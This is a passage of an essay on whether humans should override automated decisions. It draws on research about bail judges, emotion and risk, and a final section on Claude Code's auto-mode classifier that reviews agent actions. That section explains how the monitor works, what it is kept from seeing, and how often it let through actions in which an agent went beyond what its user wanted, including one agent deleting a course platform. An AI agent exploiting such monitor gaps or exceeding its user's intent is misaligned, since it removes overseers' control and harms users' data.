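The weaker judges used some of that information badly. They were more likely to detain people who had no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people whose officer's notes listed aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

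The better judges' results may have another explanation. They ordered drug and alcohol conditions about 9 percentage points more often than the weaker judges, who relied more on cash bail. A judge who gets a defendant into treatment may prevent an offence without predicting any better than the rule. If so, some of the better judges' apparent skill in overriding the rule is skill in choosing release conditions, which a simple recommendation to release or detain doesn't cover.

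The closest evidence on compromised overseers comes from how judges behaved after a shocking case. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while on release before trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate rose by a negligible 0.2 points. The graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' rate down about 12 points at its lowest, two shifts after the case.

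Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on defendants the rule rated as low-risk and on non-white defendants. The release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points, while the rate for white defendants hardly changed. Misconduct among the people released did not measurably fall. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift, which suggests that judges had not learned something lasting about risk.

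This evidence is limited. The gap between the groups is 5.8 points, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the estimates are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Angelova and colleagues also did not measure what the judges felt. They suggest that a vivid case comes to mind too easily, which can happen to someone who isn't frightened. A fixed rule would have prevented the extra detentions whether fear or easy recall caused them.

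### A randomised trial with the opposite result

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the reverse conclusion about bail. It reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. In the rest, the judge decided without it. The results come from interim data.

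Seeing the score made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge also did not get noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate upper and lower limits on how the score alone would have performed, because they knew its recommendation in every case and random assignment made the two halves of the trial comparable. Following the score alone would have meant cash bail for substantially more people who would not have committed a new crime, without clearly catching more of those who would have. The researchers conclude that replacing the judge with the score would make classification worse.

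The decisions that the judge made without seeing the score help to explain this result:

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Judge demands cash bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |

The judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases, and following the score would have raised that to about 36%. A stricter rule leads to more unnecessary demands for bail even if it ranks people by risk better than the judge does. About 25% of the people in the study were arrested again. If demanding bail unnecessarily counts as much as failing to demand it from someone who reoffends, demanding bail from one more person reduces the total number of errors only if that person is more likely than not to reoffend, and few people in such a population are. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by comparing decisions at equal release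 rates.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the rule ranked people better than the judges did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested what would happen if the county let the score decide at its existing level of strictness. Anyone giving an automated check the final word needs to know both, because a check that ranks deletions perfectly can still do damage if somebody has set it to block half of them.

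The result also depends on how much weight each error is given. For new crimes of any kind, the data favoured the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ended in a new crime. Below that ratio, they favoured neither side. In a longer version from 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that for violent crime the data favoured the judge from a ratio of only 0.35. That result is weaker than it looks because only 5% of arrestees went on to commit a violent offence, so nearly everyone a stricter score singles out will count as a mistake.

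They also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the same cases, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. This is little evidence of what AI could do today, because Llama 3 dates from 2024, is far weaker than current models, and saw only the facts that went into the score. But it does show that giving a language model the same few facts does not necessarily produce a better rule.

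The settings also differ in other ways. Cash bail in Dane County does not always mean jail, because some people pay it, while Angelova and colleagues looked at whether defendants went free. Judges who decide from a written report before a five-minute hearing have little chance to gather private information, which favors the rule. The Dane County results are broken down by the sex and race of the person arrested but not by judge, so they can't show whether judges' skill varied there as it did in the mid-Atlantic city.

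Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewing the wider literature on criminal courts, find that comparisons between humans and algorithms give mixed results and that evidence on when overrides help is limited. They also report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 from a systematic review of six pretrial scores. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. The pretrial scores therefore leave many errors for judges to correct, and a lack of errors is unlikely to explain the trouble with most judges' overrides.

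### Hiring, medicine and lie detection

Outside the courts, the pattern is similar but less precisely measured. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, *Discretion in Hiring*, which found that managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In the bail court, by contrast, frequent overriders were no worse than the rest. A manager with unusual jobs to fill might override more and hire worse for reasons unrelated to judgment, so the override rate alone is a poor basis for taking away someone's discretion.

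The evidence on doctors who depart from guidelines is mixed. According to Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and others found that patients' measurable needs did not justify most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit. People sometimes have good reasons to override, as child-welfare screeners did when they caught faulty risk scores.

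People also consider who will be blamed when they decide whether to override. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a lenient recommendation makes release less risky for the judge, who can point to it if the release goes wrong. The engineer faces the same incentive. If she overrides the check and loses the database, the log will record that she was warned, and this may deter her from a good override as easily as from a bad one.

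*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied overrides by people with almost no private information. Each of 373 members of the public read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them containing lies. Beside each account was a verdict with a confidence level, supposedly from an AI lie detector. The researchers had invented the detector and set its accuracy at either 89% or 54%. Participants could then give their own verdict on the same sliding scale as the detector's.

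The more accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, but the people who used it reached only 0.76. AUC measures how well each ranked lies against truths, not the percentage of correct answers. With the poor detector, people reached 0.57 against the detector's 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The better detector therefore helped people a lot, but they lost much of the benefit it offered.

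Participants changed the detector's accusations more than its acquittals. On a 100-point scale, they moved verdicts of "lie" an average of 19 points towards truth, and verdicts of "truth" only 5 points towards lying. They moved confident accusations furthest, partly because of how the scale works: a person who ignores the detector will end up furthest from its most extreme verdicts. The scale does not explain why accusations moved more than acquittals. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike calling someone a liar. Participants who thought they could do better than the detector also moved further from its verdicts.

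The participants were untrained and had nothing at stake, so the size of the loss doesn't generalize to engineers. But the inequality above predicts a loss here. The participants had read the same text as the supposed detector and knew nothing else about the writer, so *u* was close to zero and nearly every correction was noise. The inequality leaves out their reluctance to accuse, which biased their corrections in one direction and made the loss larger.

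### Human–AI combinations in general

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code, so many of them involved advice or joint work, with no formal override. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

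The average again covers two situations. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people. A summary from MIT Sloan, where Malone and his co-authors work, also lists creating content among the tasks in which combinations do well. Supervising an agent's deletions is closer to classification than to creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so adding people will now worsen the result on more tasks, unless they contribute something the AI lacks.

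A later re-analysis of all 74 papers in the meta-analysis suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*). The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case.

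In an updated version from August 2026, Berger and colleagues compare the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone, measuring the gap in standard deviations. The combination was worse by 0.17 without feedback and better by 0.12 with it, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. The combination was then clearly worse without feedback, by 0.31, and better by 0.30 with it, though the gain is again very uncertain. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps, and Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released.

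A hospital can also use what people know without letting them override the rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes. A formula combined the answers, and no doctor made the final decision. At the hospital, the engineer could enter her own estimate of the risk before she sees the check's result, and a fixed procedure could weigh the two. The result would then take account of her memory of the renamed server, but the procedure would limit how far her dread of another phone call could shift it.

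### Averages and skilled overseers

Most people who override a decent statistical rule make its decisions worse, at least where researchers have been able to measure the outcomes and hold strictness equal. This happens under ordinary working conditions, even when nobody is upset. It makes the third step of the removal argument more believable than the old contests alone would. But the finding describes typical overriders, and some do better than the rule. In the bail court, the average rise in misconduct of 2.4 points combined weaker judges, who raised it by about 3.5 points, with better ones, who lowered it by about 1.5.

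A policy based on the average can waste the better group's skill. Suppose ten engineers each override a check in 5% of cases. Nine are right in 45% of their overrides and the tenth in 70%. The formula for overrides gives a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy for each of the nine and a gain of two points for the tenth. Across the team, overriding lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, so abolishing it would help. Letting only the tenth engineer override would help more, raising the team's accuracy a fifth of a point above its level with no overrides.

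Skill persisted among judges in the bail court, but it was hard to identify which judges were skilled. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for statistical noise. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, however, Angelova and colleagues considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to measure any one judge's skill reliably.

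An engineer has a far shorter record. If she is right in 60% of her overrides, her employer needs roughly a hundred overrides with known outcomes to distinguish her from someone tossing a coin. At two overrides a month, collecting them would take about four years. To learn whether she is still right when she is frightened and has slept for two hours, her employer would need about a hundred overrides from nights like that.

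## What emotion does to an overseer's decisions

No employer has records of a hundred overrides by frightened engineers on two hours' sleep, so the evidence on emotion comes from people who are easier to study, such as volunteers watching film clips and judges whose football team has just lost. How well it applies to the engineer depends partly on the source of her emotion. Her dread of another outage is an *integral emotion*, because the decision she faces causes it. Anger from a quarrel with her sister that evening would be an *incidental emotion*, because its cause is unrelated to the decision.

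Most experiments deal with incidental emotion, because a researcher can show someone a sad film but can't ethically make a doctor dread killing a patient. Researchers usually assume that integral emotion works the same way. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, tested that assumption in eight experiments with 5,336 people. They made people afraid or angry about one threat, then asked how risky either that threat or an unrelated one was. Incidental anger lowered people's estimates of risk, while integral anger raised them. When both kinds pushed estimates in the same direction, integral emotion had the larger effect.

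If the same holds at work, the engineer's anger at her sister might make her approve the deletion, while anger at the agent for causing trouble might make her refuse it. Reliably detecting her anger would therefore not be enough to predict which mistake to expect.

### A moved threshold and a lost ability to tell cases apart

Signal detection theory separates two ways emotion could damage the engineer's decisions. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) applies the theory to people whose attention flags over a long watch, a problem related to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone must approve many similar requests. In the theory, every deletion produces some amount of evidence of danger. Harmful deletions produce more on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The engineer blocks any deletion whose evidence exceeds her threshold. Blocking a harmful deletion is a *hit*,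 and blocking a harmless one is a *false alarm*.

Her ability to tell the two groups apart is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and *c* is her threshold measured from the midpoint between them, then

hits = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and false alarms = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A neutral threshold is *c* = 0, and a negative one means that she blocks on weaker evidence.

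| Engineer's state | *d′* | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Quicker to block | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Worse at telling cases apart | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Both kinds of change produce the same number of false alarms, so a manager who counts only the engineer's needless blocks can't tell whether she has become more cautious or more confused. He also needs to know how many harmful deletions she lets through, which he could learn by planting some as tests.

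A threshold fixed in advance corrects only one of these two effects. Suppose that, while calm, she commits to blocking any deletion she rates above 5 out of 10 for danger. If fear has only made her less willing to tolerate danger, keeping to this rule returns her to 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If fear has halved her *d′*, she stays at 69% hits and 31% false alarms, and moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To catch 84% of harmful deletions again, she would have to block half of the harmless ones, so she needs better evidence or someone else to read it.

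Even if fear changes only her caution, so that she rates every deletion two points higher, a limit of 5 now has the effect that a limit of 3 would have had in the afternoon. The limit works better when it applies to something she doesn't have to judge while frightened, such as how much traffic a server has handled in the past day.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Under the same assumptions, the best threshold is

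*c* = ln(*β*)/*d′*,

where *β* is the number of harmless proposals for each harmful one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If one deletion in ten is harmful and losing a database is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, *β* is 9/20 and the best threshold is about −0.4. The frightened engineer at −0.5 is then closer to the ideal than her calm colleague at 0, and her errors cost about a tenth less in total. By her own goals, she is not compromised. Her fear has corrected a threshold that was too relaxed.

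### Fear, anger and disgust in the laboratory

Older theories divided emotions into pleasant and unpleasant ones and predicted that all unpleasant emotions would make people more pessimistic about risk. In 2000, Lerner and Keltner proposed the *appraisal-tendency framework* instead. In their view, each emotion comes with a way of interpreting events, which people carry into their next judgment. A frightened person sees the world as uncertain and outside her control, while an angry person feels certain and in control. Fear should therefore raise estimates of risk and anger should lower them, although both are unpleasant.

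In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), the same two psychologists found this pattern both in people prone to fear or anger and in people they had made afraid or angry. Angry people estimated risk more like happy people than like frightened people. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* found the same contrast in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised their estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both.

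On this account, an engineer refuses too many deletions when frightened and approves too many when angry. An automated check that could block deletions but never approve them would limit the damage from her anger but would not correct the refusals she makes out of fear.

Later tests have given the theory only partial support. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four experiments from 2001 with 780 Americans. The predicted pattern appeared in people's overall optimism about their future, but not in their estimates for bad events or their choices between safe and risky options. An overseer deals mostly with bad events and risky choices. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the remaining experiment, the only one that induced emotions, so their results concern people's temperaments rather than their passing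 moods.

*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experiments on passing moods. The effects differed from one emotion to another, partly as the appraisal account predicts, and did not depend on whether people's choices had financial consequences. But the samples were limited. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 7,000 participants and an analysis planned in detail beforehand. Participants watched film clips that made them calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, and then made risky choices for real money. The clips changed their emotions strongly but did not measurably change the risks they took.

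That experiment had seven groups, including one that only rated the clips. If the groups were equal in size, comparing two of them would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, but could miss a smaller one.

Emotion may affect only some people's decisions. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) combined data from their three experiments and found that incidental anger was more likely to lead to risky decisions in men than in women. In *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters et al. (2025) found that emotions carried over into later choices only among men, and more strongly when the odds were unknown. Their results also cast doubt on some of the links earlier researchers had drawn between particular emotions and risk-taking.

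Research on disgust went through a similar reversal. Many researchers had reported that a foul smell or taste makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. Landy and Goodwin, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when they corrected for this bias, the estimate fell to −0.01.

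### Acute stress

Stress seems more relevant than a sad film to an overseer answering a 2:45 a.m. alarm. Researchers often induce it by having people hold a hand in ice water, sometimes while a stranger watches. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) tested 120 people on two days and found that stress had no effect on their gambles. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments on impatience and found that stress did not make people more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

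Other experiments produced conflicting results. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, found that stress changed how 75 young people handled known odds, but not how they felt about unknown ones. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, combined the ice water with a singing task and studied only men. Stress made them choose fewer options that were advantageous in the long run and adjust less to changing risks. Adjusting less would matter for an overseer, who has to notice when a request is no longer routine.

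Gambles reveal people's preferences but give little evidence about whether stress affects the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Two experiments measured that ability directly while participants knew they might receive an electric shock. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* (2022), threat slightly improved target detection, from a *d′* of 1.55 to 1.66, and did not detectably move participants' threshold. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* (2024), people judged whether behaviour was aggressive. Threat more than doubled their reported anxiety but changed neither their *d′* nor their threshold.

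These results count against the idea that anxiety simply makes people worse at telling things apart. But the volunteers knew that the shock could not seriously hurt them and that their mistakes would not harm anyone else. Much harsher stress does appear to impair performance. In 2004, the psychiatrist Charles Morgan and his colleagues studied more than 500 American service members at a survival school that put them through mock interrogations as prisoners of war. About a day after their release, the trainees picked the right interrogator from a live line-up about 62% of the time after a mild interrogation, and about 30% of the time after one that involved physical confrontation. However, their task was to remember a face, which is quite different from reading a log.

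### Judges after a football loss

Court records show trained people making consequential decisions in their own jobs, which laboratory experiments can't do. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders whom 209 Louisiana judges sentenced during football seasons from 1996 to 2012. The Louisiana State University football team has a devoted following in the state. Eren and Mocan used bookmakers' forecasts to separate the team's surprising defeats from expected ones. Once they account for the forecast, the result of a game should be close to chance.

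When LSU lost a game that bookmakers expected it to win by at least four points, judges gave sentences about 32 days longer over the following week than they did after it won such a game. That is an increase of about 6% on the average sentence of 514 days. The effect was gone by the second week. Surprise wins had no measurable effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers expected to be close. Unexpected results of other prominent college teams did not affect sentences either, as we would expect if the judges' feelings about LSU were responsible.

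The result depends on only 14 surprise defeats in 17 seasons and the 781 sentences that followed them. Anything else that made judges harsher in two or three of those weeks could account for much of the effect. Eren and Mocan report that they still find the effect after accounting for all the sentences in a week sharing the same game, but with a standard error of 13 days, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 58 days.

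Judges who had studied at LSU as undergraduates added 72 days to sentences, while the others added 11, which was not statistically significant. This fits the emotional explanation well, but the 61-day gap is uncertain, with a standard error of about 31 days if the two estimates are independent. Black defendants received about 43 extra days and white defendants about 5. In the data as a whole, Eren and Mocan found no difference between sentences for black and white defendants after accounting for the offence and other factors. The average effect of 32 days may therefore reflect a larger effect that falls mainly on black defendants.

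Judges' moods after the losses affected how long they sentenced juveniles, but not how often they chose custody over probation, which is the more consequential decision. Louisiana had no mandatory guidelines for sentence length, and judges already varied widely in the sentences they gave.

A larger study, *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2025), supports the general idea with an analysis of 1.5 million decisions over three decades. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum petitions the day after their city's professional football team won than the day after it lost. The effect was mostly on asylum seekers without a lawyer. Federal district judges also gave 0.6 percentage points fewer prison sentences after a win, but only judges born in the state where they lived showed this effect. Since lawyers and defendants are the same whoever the judge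 is, this pattern suggests the judges' own mood was responsible.

The result for asylum judges is firmer than the one for district judges, because Chen had earlier found no comparable effect among district judges. Chen and Loecher also report that bad weather has the opposite effect to a win, but this conflicts with the best evidence on weather.

### Hot days and hungry judges

In 2019, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that American immigration judges were less likely to grant asylum on warmer days, even though they worked in air-conditioned buildings. Across about 207,000 cases, they found that a 10°F increase lowered the grant rate by 1.1 percentage points. Spamann's *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”* (2022) found several errors in the data. The study had used weather from Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia, recorded weather at the wrong hours by treating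 Greenwich time as local time, and counted withdrawn or abandoned applications as denials.

Correcting the errors reduced the estimate to 0.4 points, with a standard error just as large. When Spamann extended the period from five years to thirty, warmer days were associated with slightly more grants rather than fewer, and an effect as large as the original estimate became very unlikely. He also found no effect of weather on federal criminal sentences.

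Heyes and Saberian accepted several of the corrections but recovered their result by leaving out Chinese applicants, arguing that a special law applied to many of those cases. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025). He rejected the exclusion because judges differed as widely over Chinese applicants as over everyone else, so they plainly had discretion. He also tested Heyes and Saberian's separate finding that heat reduced grants of parole in California. The corrected effect was 3.6 points in their data for 2012 to 2015, but 0.4 in the next four years, with a standard error of 0.8.

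Roodman concludes that the only viable explanation for the original result is publication bias or some other filtering of results. Studies elsewhere found that heat was associated with harsher outcomes in Texas and India but made essentially no difference in New South Wales.

The most famous study of this kind, published in 2011 by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that judges grow mentally tired and fall back on refusing.

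Other researchers soon pointed out that the order of cases was not random. The boards usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last, and such prisoners succeed less often. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Even with randomly ordered cases, the simulation produced a drop in favourable rulings of similar size and shape. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so the short cases left at the end of a session would mostly be refusals, and the postponed long cases would begin the next one.

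His simulation assumes that judges or their staff can guess roughly how long the next case will take, but Danziger and his colleagues say that the judges did not know its details. When the simulated judges had no foresight, the drop shrank to about 15 percentage points, all of it due to the original study's decision to discard the last 5% of cases in each session. Either way, hunger is unlikely to explain the fall in the original study, which is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested whether mental exertion exhausts people's self-control, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Lakens argues in *Impossibly Hungry Judges* that no plausible psychological effect is strong enough to produce the pattern in the judges' rulings.

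People nevertheless often cited the study to argue for AI in court, since machines don't get hungry. Legal scholars have warned against using it this way. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have taken on the risks of a new system to fix a problem that may never have existed. The story also makes courts look so arbitrary that almost any algorithm seems better, which discourages people from asking how accurate the algorithm is.

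### Fear on a warship

The military case for removing frightened people from decisions involves a far stronger emotion than disappointment over football. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military jets used. The crew took it for an attacking fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, while the ship's computer system recorded it as climbing. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot down the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

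The Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew had come to expect an attack and misread the evidence to fit, so in signal detection terms the problem was more than a low threshold. A rule set calmly beforehand to fire only at descending aircraft would not have helped as long as somebody reported a climbing aircraft as descending. An alarm that took the altitude directly from the computer might have helped.

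The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses the Vincennes in his argument that robots could fight more humanely than people. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot has no instinct to protect itself, so it doesn't have to shoot first when it is unsure. He adds that it lacks the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgment, and that it needn't ignore information that contradicts what it expects. Arkin also cites an American army survey from Iraq in which angrier soldiers were more likely to report mistreating civilians. The survey can't show that anger was the cause, because soldiers who had seen more fighting had both more reason to be angry and more opportunity to mistreat people.

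Arkin is right that a machine could have read the altitude correctly, but it is much less clear that it would have held its fire. The airliner was flying towards the ship and did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and a rule written for a ship in battle might have treated both as signs of a threat. The rule's designers would also have worried about firing too late, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes that was not in the gunfight, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. That suggests asking someone who is not under attack, rather than removing people from the decision.

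One disaster also says little about how often fear leads to disaster. Nobody investigates a frightened crew that correctly holds its fire.

### Emotion as information and restraint

Emotion can add noise to decisions, but it also seems to help people make good ones. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who felt little about their choices after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. They kept their intelligence but ruined their finances and family lives. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings, which he called *somatic markers*, to the options people consider. On his account, a tightening stomach can steer someone away from an option before she can explain what is wrong with it.

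The main evidence comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues devised. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose $250 overall for every ten cards because of occasional large penalties. The other two pay $50 a card but gain $250 overall for every ten. Healthy players gradually switched to the $50 decks, while Damasio's patients kept choosing the $100 decks. The healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say it was bad.

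Critics have attacked each part of this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully during the game and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so the sweating may have accompanied knowledge they already had. When other researchers gave the good decks the bigger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing a good deck, which suggests that their bodies were reacting to the size of the stakes. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah gave similar patients a version in which the bad decks did not start with a run of wins, and the patients played normally. Their trouble in the original game may have been unlearning a first impression rather than lacking warning feelings.

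Even if this criticism is right, feelings can reflect experience that a person has not yet put into words. Stanislav Petrov recalled a gut feeling that a Soviet missile warning in 1983 was false, and that feeling may have come from such experience. The engineer's unease might come from a server name that she half remembers. In the earlier override calculation, such unease combines some private information, *u*, with noise, ε. It is more likely to be informative if it would fade when the facts changed. If she would feel just as uneasy about deleting an empty test server, her unease probably comes from her manager's phone calls.

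Emotion can also stop people from carrying out orders. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers. He landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. By his own account he was furious. The killers were frightened and angry too, so the example can't show that emotion improves conduct on balance. But anyone who argues for taking emotion out of decisions has to weigh the loss of reactions like Thompson's against the benefit of preventing panic.

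Arkin came to think that his robots needed some equivalent of guilt. He and Patrick Ulam designed a system with a numerical "guilt" level that rises whenever an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As the level rises, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons, and eventually to all of them. This reproduces one useful effect of guilt, but only for the kinds of damage the designers thought to measure.

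### How large the effect is

The evidence supports an effect of between zero and about a tenth of a standard deviation for moods with an unrelated cause. Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected estimate for disgust is at the top of that range, as is the Louisiana result, where a surprise defeat added 32 days to sentences that had a standard deviation of 339 days. Moving the engineer's neutral threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise her hit rate from 84% to 86% and her false alarm rate from 16% to 18%. If harmful and harmless deletions were equally common, her overall accuracy would hardly change.

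Asylum decisions vary much more between judges than they do with football results. Spamann notes that even after adjusting for the kinds of cases they hear, the asylum grant rates of the middle half of immigration judges span more than 20 percentage points. The football effect that Chen and Loecher found is 1.4 points.

Strong integral emotion could matter much more, but nobody has measured how well overseers do their work while afraid of its consequences. The closest figures come from the survival-school trainees, whose success at recognising a face halved, and the weaker bail judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points after a shocking case. But the trainees were tested on memory, and the judges' change may not have involved fear.

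How much the engineer's fear should count depends on which kind of damage it does. Suppose that harmful and harmless deletions are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, and an automated check is right 80% of the time. When calm, the engineer is right 84% of the time. If fear lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation, five times the largest effect that the mood studies support, she is right 81% of the time, still slightly better than the check. If fear halves her *d′*, she is right only 69% of the time, and the check should overrule her.

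## Human and automated reviewers of AI agents

The check in that example, which is right 80% of the time, is hypothetical, but companies now use automated reviewers of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large comparison of its own automated reviewers and human reviewers in Claude Code, the agent Grigorev used when he deleted his course platform.

### From approval prompts to a classifier

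An *approval prompt* pauses an agent just before it acts. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user, who is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, approves or refuses each request and can also write rules that let certain commands through from then on.

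In auto mode, a second language model called the *classifier* answers in her place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, from March 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, skip the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier reviews the rest, including most commands and web requests.

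The classifier receives only the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the contents of files and websites, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. This leaves out some relevant facts. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. The hospital's inventory check, by contrast, has a list of live servers but no record of what the engineer asked for.

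More than twenty rules describe what the classifier should block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, and skipping the checks on shared systems. A vague request does not count as permission. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete copies of the code on a shared server, the classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

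The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks, the second looks at the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous commands. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

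When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the user, and if no user is present, the program stops. Auto mode therefore changes the user's role to setting rules beforehand and taking over when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent.

### The August 2026 experiment

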